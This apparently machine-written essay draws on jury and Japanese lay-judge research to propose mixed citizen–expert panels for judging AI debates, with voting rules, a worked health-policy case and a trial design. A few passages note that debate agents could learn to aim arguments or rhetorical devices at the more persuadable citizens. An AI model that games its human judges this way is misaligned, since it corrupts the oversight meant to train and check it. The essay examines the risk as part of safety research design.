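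In 2024 the polling company YouGov surveyed almost 8,000 people in Britain, including nearly 1,000 who had sat on a jury that reached a verdict. According to YouGov's *Jury service leaves Britons with positive opinion of justice system*, 60 per cent of these jurors felt positive about the justice system afterwards and 10 per cent felt negative. Among the jurors, 67 per cent would choose a jury if they were accused of a crime, compared with 54 per cent of the public.

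YouGov had not questioned the jurors before they served, so some of the gap may reflect who ends up on a jury. Other surveys ask jurors whether their opinion has changed. Hans reports that 63 per cent of more than 8,000 American jurors had a higher opinion of jury service after doing it. In South Korea, 63 per cent of jurors felt more positive after serving and 2 per cent more negative. These answers depend on jurors accurately remembering their earlier opinions.

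Hans and colleagues note that researchers know less about how serving on a mixed court changes people's attitudes. In Japan, 97.4 per cent of lay judges who answered the courts' questionnaire for the 2025 fiscal year called the experience good or very good, according to a leaflet from the Japanese courts. In the 2022 questionnaire, which Yanase analyses, 39.1 per cent said they had not wanted to serve, while 96.3 per cent were glad of the experience. So about nine in ten of those who had not wanted to serve were glad they did, even if the 3.7 per cent who were not glad were all among them ((39.1 − 3.7) / 39.1 ≈ 0.91).

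However, lay judges can have a good experience without coming to trust the courts more. The Japanese legal scholar Takayuki Ii criticised the questionnaire in 2015 because it had no question about whether lay judges' trust had changed. Yanase replies that the omission does not matter for judging the reform, since the law aims to raise the whole public's trust.

Serving on a jury or as a lay judge does little to change opinion across a whole population. In the YouGov survey, 12 per cent of people had served on a jury that reached a verdict. If 54 per cent of the public and 67 per cent of those jurors would choose a jury, about 52 per cent of everyone else would. Even if service caused the entire difference, it raised the national figure by less than two percentage points. In Japan, where 1 person in 220 ever serves, national trust would rise by less than half a percentage point even if every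 lay judge went from distrust to trust.

### What everyone else thinks

A court that wants the public's trust therefore has to earn it from people who never sit on the bench. The Supreme Court of Japan surveys about 2,000 people across the country every year. Ii doubted that the reform had achieved its purpose because fewer respondents in 2014 than in 2009 thought that trials had become more trustworthy or easier to understand. Yanase objected that the share calling trials more trustworthy had recovered by 2022 and passed its 2009 level.

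| | 2009 | 2014 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials have become more trustworthy (until 2019) or are trustworthy (from 2020) | 40.9% | 37.9% | 35.5% | 46.5% | 43.6% | 45.3% |
| Trials have become easier to understand | 46.3% | 31.7% | 27.6% | 19.7% | 19.8% | 19.2% |
| Candidates whom the court excused at their request | 53.1% | 64.4% | 66.7% | 66.3% | 67.4% | – |
| Summoned candidates who came to court | 83.9% | 71.4% | 68.6% | 69.7% | 69.8% | – |

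The figures for 2025 come from the Supreme Court of Japan's *Survey of the Public's Opinion on the Implementation of the Saiban-in System* (2026), based on interviews in January and February 2026. A note in that survey undermines Yanase's comparison. Until 2019 the court asked whether trials had become "more trustworthy", and since 2020 it has asked whether they are trustworthy. Agreement had drifted downwards under the old wording, apart from some good years. It jumped by eleven points in the year the wording changed and has since stayed between about 44 and 48 per cent. The surveys therefore don't show the recovery that Yanase describes, or a collapse in trust.

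Hans's comparison from a 2011 survey by the same court has a similar problem. Hans reports that the share of people who found trials comprehensible rose from 6 to 45 per cent with the reform, but these figures appear to come from two different questions. In Yanase's data for that survey, 6.4 per cent disagreed that trials before the reform had been hard to understand, and 44.8 per cent agreed that trials had since become easier. In Hans's account, people rated the fairness of outcomes almost the same before and after the reform, at 46 and 47 per cent.

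Even a real rise would be hard to attribute to the lay judges. Japan introduced them everywhere at once, so no region without them was left for comparison, and it had given victims a larger role in trials about half a year earlier.

The 2026 survey also suggests why lay judges' good experiences have so little effect on other people. Only 1.4 per cent of people who knew about the system said that taking part in a trial had shaped their impression of it, while 73.3 per cent named television. Only 8.9 per cent knew that about 97 per cent of former lay judges were glad to have served, and 19 per cent knew that former lay judges may talk about what they saw in open court.

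People can also trust the process without accepting the results. In the same survey, 45.3 per cent called trials trustworthy, but only 23.2 per cent found the outcomes convincing. Most of the rest had no view, which is reasonable for people who have not followed the cases.

### When citizens decline to serve

The argument from a fair chance assumes that people can take up the chance when it comes. In 2009, Japanese courts excused 53.1 per cent of the candidates they had drawn for trials, and by 2022 they excused 67.4 per cent. Of those still under a duty to appear, 83.9 per cent came in 2009 and 69.8 per cent in 2022. Taken together, about 39 of every 100 people drawn for a trial reached the selection day in 2009, and about 23 in 2022. (This assumes that nearly all excusals came before that day.)

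In Yanase's view, people who ask to be excused are using a legal right and trust the court to decide fairly, while people who ignore a summons either do not know that attendance is compulsory or expect no penalty. No court has ever imposed the fine of up to 100,000 yen for failing to attend. Attendance fell to 63.9 per cent in 2017 and then partly recovered, perhaps because courts began resending unanswered summonses.

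Many of those who decline are simply old. According to the Japanese courts' *Questionnaire Responses*, 24.8 per cent of the 198,500 people on the 2025 list of candidates claimed a standard legal ground for declining, and 72.4 per cent of these claims came from people aged 70 or over. A healthy 72-year-old who prefers not to serve has had a fair chance to serve, but a carer who cannot leave a sick parent has not. Courts could help by paying for a replacement carer.

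Refusals also affect who serves. A judge on the Supreme Court's staff found that lay judges resembled the population in age, sex and occupation, but Yanase thinks their attitudes matter more. About 40 per cent of lay judges said they had wanted to serve, while in the public survey only 17.9 per cent were willing to serve without being obliged to. Another 41.3 per cent would serve only as a duty, and 34.3 per cent would refuse even if it were a duty.

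An AI developer cannot require anyone to judge debates. If Japan's figures are a guide, fewer than one in five people would accept an invitation, and those who did would probably not be typical. Pivaty and colleagues report that people are less willing to take part when they doubt their own knowledge and skills. In Britain, 39 per cent of people with a degree would rather do jury service than avoid it, compared with 23 per cent of people with no qualifications above the school exams taken at 16. An open invitation to judge technical debates would therefore attract confident, educated people. Confidence, however, was a poor guide to accuracy in the experiment with detective stories. Good pay and a second draw that corrects for education would reduce the problem.

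### Experts, citizens or both

Surveys find that people's preferences among kinds of judges vary by country. The British public would rather face a jury than a judge, by 54 to 24 per cent. Dutch interviewees, who are used to professional judges, preferred a mixed panel to a jury. In Japan, about half the public agreed in every survey from 2009 to 2022 that citizens should take part in matters such as criminal trials instead of leaving them to the state and its experts. About a fifth disagreed.

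One Japanese survey question comes closer to comparing actual decisions. When courts suspend a prison sentence, they may place the offender under supervision. Professional judges alone ordered supervision in 32.1 per cent of suspended sentences, and mixed panels in 54.2 per cent. In an earlier round of the Supreme Court's survey, 51.4 per cent of the public found this difference appropriate and 10.2 per cent did not. But the sentences came from different periods, 2006 to 2009 and 2017 to 2021. People may also have approved of the supervision without caring who ordered it.

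None of these comparisons holds the verdict constant. To find out whether the panel itself matters, researchers would have to show people the same verdict with the same reasons, and tell some that experts had reached it, others that citizens had, and others that a mixed panel had. Some verdicts should be ones the participants dislike, since a panel's legitimacy matters most when people disagree with the result. Such an experiment would measure only perceived legitimacy. If people trusted a mixed panel more even when its citizens had merely copied the experts, the panel would give the developer undeserved protection from criticism.

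### Whose citizens should sit?

A court has authority over a territory and can draw lay judges from the voters who live there, but the verdict in an AI debate trains a system that people in many countries may use. The argument from a fair chance would give all of them a claim to sit on the panel. It would also give one to some people who never use the system, such as a friend whom a woman is hiding and whom the system advises her to hand over.

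A debate verdict doesn't bind users who can ignore the advice or choose another system, so their claim is weaker. The same isn't true of the friend, or of an applicant whose case an official decides with the system's help.

Drawing every panel from the developer's own country would be simplest, but it would exclude most users. Hans and colleagues observe that online trials make it possible to imagine panels whose members come from different countries. A worldwide lottery would give every user the same chance of serving, but if a developer held 500 debates a year with six citizens on each panel, for a system with a billion users, that chance would be about 1 in 333,000 a year. A Japanese citizen's chance of serving in the courts is 1 in 10,000. A country with 1 per cent of the users would fill about 30 of the 3,000 seats over the year, but 94 per cent of the panels would include nobody from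 that country (0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94).

Who sits on the bench matters for perceived legitimacy because some of the Dutch interviewees thought lay judges could raise trust if people saw citizens like themselves there. It also matters for the verdicts. A juror's nationality should make little difference to judging whether a drug causes a side effect, but a worldwide majority could impose its outlook on loyalty and the law on countries that see the matter differently.

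Separate national panels would avoid this if the developer trained the system to answer differently in each country. But they could be worse for minorities within a country. Where the police hunt dissidents, a large majority of a national panel might favor obedience over loyalty. The friend in hiding would have had the same chance of a seat as everyone else, but a fair lottery is not enough to justify that verdict to the friend. The system would also need limits that no panel could remove by vote, and someone other than the panel would have to set them.

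## A mixed panel for AI debates: its rules, a worked case and a test

A lottery can put citizens on a panel, but it cannot stop the experts beside them from settling every verdict. Suppose a developer asks six citizens and three domain experts to judge debates about health policy. The panel could work like this:

1. Every member reads the debate alone, casts a private first ballot and writes down a reason.
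2. A chair without a vote opens the discussion, and the citizens speak first.
3. The citizens question the experts, who answer without saying which agent should win.
4. The experts argue for their own views, and everyone discusses the debate.
5. Everyone votes again in private. An agent wins only with a majority of the citizens and a majority of the experts.
6. The developer publishes both groups' counts from both ballots.

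This design is an illustration, not a recommendation. No published study appears to have tested the six rules together, and each has a cost.

The numbers have some support from Japan. Fujita (2020), in *A review of psychological studies on the saiban-in system conducted in Japan*, describes an earlier study of citizens who sat in mock trials with different ratios of citizens to judges, which led Fujita to propose about two citizens for every judge. Another researcher compared panels of three judges with either four or ten citizens, and concluded that judges were more prominent on the smaller panel while citizens took the initiative on the larger one. But each member of a large panel speaks less, and factions form more easily.

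### What each rule is for and what it costs

The first ballot records what citizens think before an expert influences them. In one experiment that Fujita reviews, laypeople discussed a case with someone playing a professional judge. Many moved towards the judge's view, and they became more confident. Time to read may matter as much as the ballot. In another experiment, a judge's opinion that the defendant was guilty had little influence on people who had read a 7-page account of the crime, but strongly influenced those who had read 20 pages. Citizens who have to rush through a long technical debate will probably lean on the experts, whatever the voting rules.

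Murayama (2016) tested a method that gave participants private time to organise the information before an expert led the discussion, using a table that listed the disputed issues in chronological order. When the expert argued for the more serious charge of murder, this method left participants more satisfied with the verdict, but satisfied participants may still have had little influence.

American courts routinely forbid jurors to discuss the evidence before deliberation, to keep them from making up their minds too early. Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation* explains that some states, including Arizona, have relaxed the ban. A first ballot could cause a similar problem, because people who have written down a vote may defend it even against a good correction.

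Citizens speak first so that they do not simply endorse what an expert has said. Before Japan's reform took effect, the psychologist Sugimori proposed that judges speak last, that members share opinions in anonymous notes and that everyone dress alike. In a later study, people read descriptions of a deliberation in which either a judge or a citizen gave the first opinion. Who spoke first affected how fair they thought the process was and whether they could accept the result, but Fujita does not report which order they preferred.

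Making citizens speak first can also silence them. *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani, 2001) analyses committees whose members want to appear well informed. They may hide what they know and follow the others, and speaking in order of increasing expertise is not always the best remedy.

A simplified calculation shows one way this can happen. Suppose everyone starts out 70 per cent sure that agent A is right. A citizen's own reading of the debate is right 60 per cent of the time, and an expert's 75 per cent. A citizen whose reading favours agent B should still be 61 per cent sure of A. A citizen who speaks first and wants to look right will therefore name A either way, and the others learn nothing. But if an expert speaks first and favours B, the panel's confidence in A falls to 44 per cent. The citizen's own reading then decides which answer looks better, so the citizen has a reason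 to voice it. Anonymous notes would help because nobody risks looking foolish by writing one.

A chair without a vote keeps the experts from controlling the agenda. In a study of six mock panels in Japan, the members raised the fewest issues when the person playing the judge had set the issues for them, though six panels are too few to be sure of this. The chair also costs money, and a chair who knows little about medicine may let the panel spend half an hour on a side issue or cut off an important one.

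Experts who answer questions before they argue can share their knowledge without immediately pressing a conclusion. Similarly, South Korean judges may explain a case to jurors but not name a verdict. No experiment appears to have tested this rule on its own. Fujita reports a warning from the psychologist Takagi that citizens tend to seek instruction from the judge, which turns the deliberation into a classroom. A question session could encourage this.

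Experts can also argue for a side through the way they word their answers. An expert might say that a screening programme saves 30 lives a year, or that it saves one life for every 4,000 people screened. If the programme screens 120,000 people a year, both are true, but the second sounds less impressive. The experts could write their answers separately, so that citizens see where they differ, though this would take longer.

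### Evidence on the double-majority rule

The double-majority rule prevents either group from outvoting the other. The closest evidence comes from an experiment on gender, which the political scientists Christopher Karpowitz and Tali Mendelberg describe in *Democracy and Influence in Small Groups*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council. They randomly assigned people to groups of five and asked each group how to redistribute the money its members would earn from a later task. Some groups decided by majority, and others had to agree unanimously.

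Under majority rule, a woman in a group with four men did about 12 per cent of the talking, compared with an equal share of 20 per cent. Members were also less likely to name an outnumbered woman as the most influential person, even allowing for the larger number of men. Requiring unanimity sharply reduced these gaps. Karpowitz and Mendelberg think the requirement makes members see that every vote matters.

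A double majority requires less agreement than unanimity, since two citizens and one expert can still be outvoted. Expertise may also work differently from gender, because deferring to an expert is sometimes sensible. Unanimity helped men speak up when women outnumbered them, so it may benefit whichever group is in the minority, which on a panel of six citizens and three experts is the experts.

Pressure to agree can also make people conform. Carro and colleagues ran three-member panels of AI judges using copies of one model. Judges in the minority on these panels changed their answer 25 per cent of the time when the panel did not have to agree and 54 per cent of the time when it did. People may react differently, but the result is a reason to let a panel finish without naming a winner.

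Many panels would fail to reach a verdict. Suppose again that each citizen is right 60 per cent of the time and each expert 80 per cent, and that they vote independently. Majorities of both groups then choose the same answer on only 51 per cent of questions, though that answer is right 96 per cent of the time. Some of the failures occur because six citizens can split evenly. With seven, the panel would reach a verdict on 67 per cent of questions and be right on 95 per cent of those. The rule also lets any two experts block a verdict that all the citizens support.

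### Publishing the counts

If the developer publishes the citizens' and experts' vote counts separately, outsiders can see whether the citizens had any influence. In *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues recommend recording each judge's verdict, reasons and expertise, and the full transcript in order. Existing collections of debates rarely include all of this, which makes it hard to study how judges decide.

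Publishing the counts could cause two problems. When the three experts vote unanimously, the count reveals how each of them voted, so an expert might vote with an employer or a professional body in mind. The counts could also help the agents exploit the panel. If training shows that citizens change their minds more easily than experts, the agents will learn to aim their arguments at the citizens. The developer could reduce both problems by publishing the counts for many debates at once and keeping the detailed counts out of the training data.

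### A worked case

Suppose a regional health service can afford only one new programme. It could fund home nurses to care for 400 people a year in the last months of their lives, or heart checks that would prevent about 30 deaths a year. Agent A proposes the nurses, and agent B argues for the heart checks. On the first ballot, the citizens vote 5 to 1 for the nurses, and the experts vote 3 to 0 against the nurses. After the discussion, two citizens switch, so the citizens are split 3 to 3 and the experts are still unanimous.

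A criminal court only has to decide whether there are enough votes to convict, because otherwise it acquits. If an AI panel treated the nurses the same way, they would pass 5 to 4 on the first ballot under a simple majority. They would fail under a two-thirds rule, which requires six votes, and under a double majority. They would also fail under Japan's rule, because no expert supports them. After the discussion, they would fail 3 to 6 under every rule.

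But an AI debate has two agents, and agent B does not win just because agent A fails to meet the condition. If both agents have to meet it, the results are different.

| Voting rule | First ballot (5 for A, 4 for B) | After discussion (3 for A, 6 for B) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | A wins | B wins |
| Two thirds, or 6 of 9 | No winner | B wins |
| Japan's rule: 5 of 9, including at least one citizen and one expert | No winner | B wins |
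| Double majority | No winner | No winner |

Under the double-majority rule, agent B does not win even with six votes, because only three of the six citizens support it.

The final count of 3 to 6 does not show who was in the minority, which could have been three citizens, three experts or some of each. It also does not show how the panel got there. At least three different discussions could have ended with the same votes:

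- **Nobody switched.** The citizens were split 3 to 3 from the start.
- **An expert found a mistake.** Agent A had counted 300 patients whom a hospice already visits, so the nurses would help only 100 new people. Two citizens checked the transcript and changed their votes.
- **An expert relied on rank.** A professor of public health said that serious planners always count lives saved. Two citizens felt naive and changed their votes.

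The two ballots together rule out the first explanation, but only the members' reasons can distinguish between the other two. The case also deserves a close look because the initial majority lost, whereas groups usually end up with the view that most members held at the start, according to the research that Fujita reviews.

### What the AI system should learn from the panel

The developer can train the system on a verdict, train it on a split label, or leave the debate out of training. A verdict records which agent won. A split label records the two groups' votes separately, so the system can learn that citizens and experts disagree.

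| What happened | What to teach |
|---|---|
| The panel voted once, without discussion: citizens 5 to 1 for the nurses, experts 0 to 3 | A split label |
| Two citizens switched because agent A had miscounted the patients | A verdict that the nurses would help 100 new people, and a split label on which programme should come first |
| Two citizens switched because of the professor's rank | Nothing from the second ballot, and the split label from the first |
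| Nobody can tell why the two citizens switched | Nothing, until a new panel has judged the same debate |
| Three citizens switched because of the miscount, so both groups now have a majority for the heart checks | A verdict for agent B |

A single number cannot replace the split label, because the developer's choice of how to average the votes would decide the winner. In the Google DeepMind experiment, each side's reward was its share of the judge's votes. Under that rule, agent A would receive 5/9, or 0.56, on the first ballot and win. If each group counted for half, agent A would receive (5/6 + 0/3) / 2 = 0.42 and lose.

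With a split label, the system could tell a planner that most citizens on the panel cared more about dying at home, that the experts cared more about preventing deaths, and what reasons each group gave. The planner would still have to decide. The system should not report that 83 per cent of the public wants the nurses just because five of six citizens did. If the public were evenly divided, six randomly chosen citizens would favour the nurses by at least 5 to 1 about 11 per cent of the time (7/64). Several panels would have to judge the same question before their votes were much of a guide to public opinion.

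Teaching the system nothing avoids spreading a doubtful verdict, but it also discards many useful ones. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgments made with at least 85 points of confidence, three quarters of those were right, but only 28 per cent of all the judgments remained. The discarded questions would often be the disputed ones, and the system would answer them according to whatever the rest of its training had favoured.

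### A trial of the idea

A trial could randomly assign debates and people to five kinds of panel.

| Panel | Members | How they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens alone | 9 citizens | They discuss the debate and vote |
| Experts alone | 3 experts | They discuss the debate and vote |
| Mixed, without discussion | 6 citizens, 3 experts | They vote privately |
| Mixed, with ordinary discussion | 6 citizens, 3 experts | An expert presides, and they discuss the debate and vote |
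| Mixed, with protective rules | 6 citizens, 3 experts | They follow the six rules |

The researchers should count every panel's final votes by simple majority, and report separately how often the double-majority rule would have left a debate without a winner. Otherwise the panel with protective rules could look more accurate only because it left the hard debates undecided.

Measuring who changed their mind requires a vote before the discussion, but an early vote is also one of the protective rules. Half of the panels with ordinary discussion could therefore vote privately first, and the other half could go straight to the discussion. If their final verdicts differ, the early vote has changed how people deliberate.

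The trial would not show which of the six rules made a difference. Testing every combination would take 2⁶ = 64 kinds of panel. It would be more practical to test the whole set first and, if it works, remove one rule at a time.

Testing even five kinds of panel would take many people. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent, researchers need about 350 verdicts from each kind. If every panel judged ten debates, that would take 36 panels of each kind, with 972 citizens and 432 experts across all five kinds. This assumes that a panel's ten verdicts are independent, so the real number would be higher. Detecting the gap calculated earlier between three experts (89.6 per cent) and a mixed panel with equal votes (86.0 per cent) would take about 1,300 verdicts from each kind.

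The trial would measure four things.

**Accuracy.** Some debates should have answers that nobody on the panel can know, such as the result of a medical trial that has finished but not been published. The researchers would also have to test the experts' knowledge beforehand, because people who said they knew the subject judged no better in the detective experiment. Other debates should be about priorities, where accuracy cannot be measured but the other three outcomes can.

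On questions with known answers, researchers can compare how often citizens adopt the experts' majority view when it is right and when it is wrong. If citizens who disagree at first adopt it 40 per cent of the time when it is right and 10 per cent when it is wrong, they are probably responding to arguments. If both figures are 40 per cent, they are probably following rank, or following other people regardless of rank. In one Japanese study of sentencing that Fujita reviews, hearing someone else's opinion made people more confident and their sentences heavier, whether it came from a judge or another citizen. Citizen-only panels would show how far people follow a majority that has no special rank. Researchers should also record how often experts move towards the citizens' view.

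**Resistance to manipulation.** The researchers could measure how far verdicts move towards the side that uses a rhetorical device, as in the detective debates. Liu and colleagues asked participants about these devices only after the verdict, so that nobody was looking for them while reading. The trial should also let the opponent reply to the device and include agents trained against earlier panels. Liu and colleagues suggest borrowing from courts, where checklists and explicit criteria have made judges' decisions more consistent. A checklist could become a seventh rule.

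To measure whether outsiders accept the verdict, the test would ask people who did not serve on the panel, including many who disagree with the verdict, to read it with its reasons and a description of the panel. Half should also see how many citizens and how many experts voted each way, to show whether publishing a split makes people trust the panel more or less.

The strongest support for using citizens alone would be a finding that nine citizens are about as accurate as the mixed panels and no easier to manipulate. The case would be stronger still if citizens on mixed panels followed wrong experts as often as right ones, even under the protective rules, because the experts would then be putting pressure on citizens without making the panel more accurate.

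The case for using only experts would be stronger if three experts were more accurate and harder to manipulate than every mixed panel, and outsiders accepted their verdicts just as readily. On questions of priority, greater accuracy would not support that case, so its advocates would have to rely on the other measures, and acceptance shows only perceived legitimacy.

The case for seating citizens and experts together would be stronger if the panel with protective rules matched the experts' accuracy and outsiders accepted its verdicts more readily. Langbein's defence would require only that the panel do better than a machine judge, while Yanase's would also require experts to move towards the citizens sometimes. If the mixed panel that only voted did as well as the one that talked under protective rules, the result would support seating both groups but give little reason to make them deliberate.
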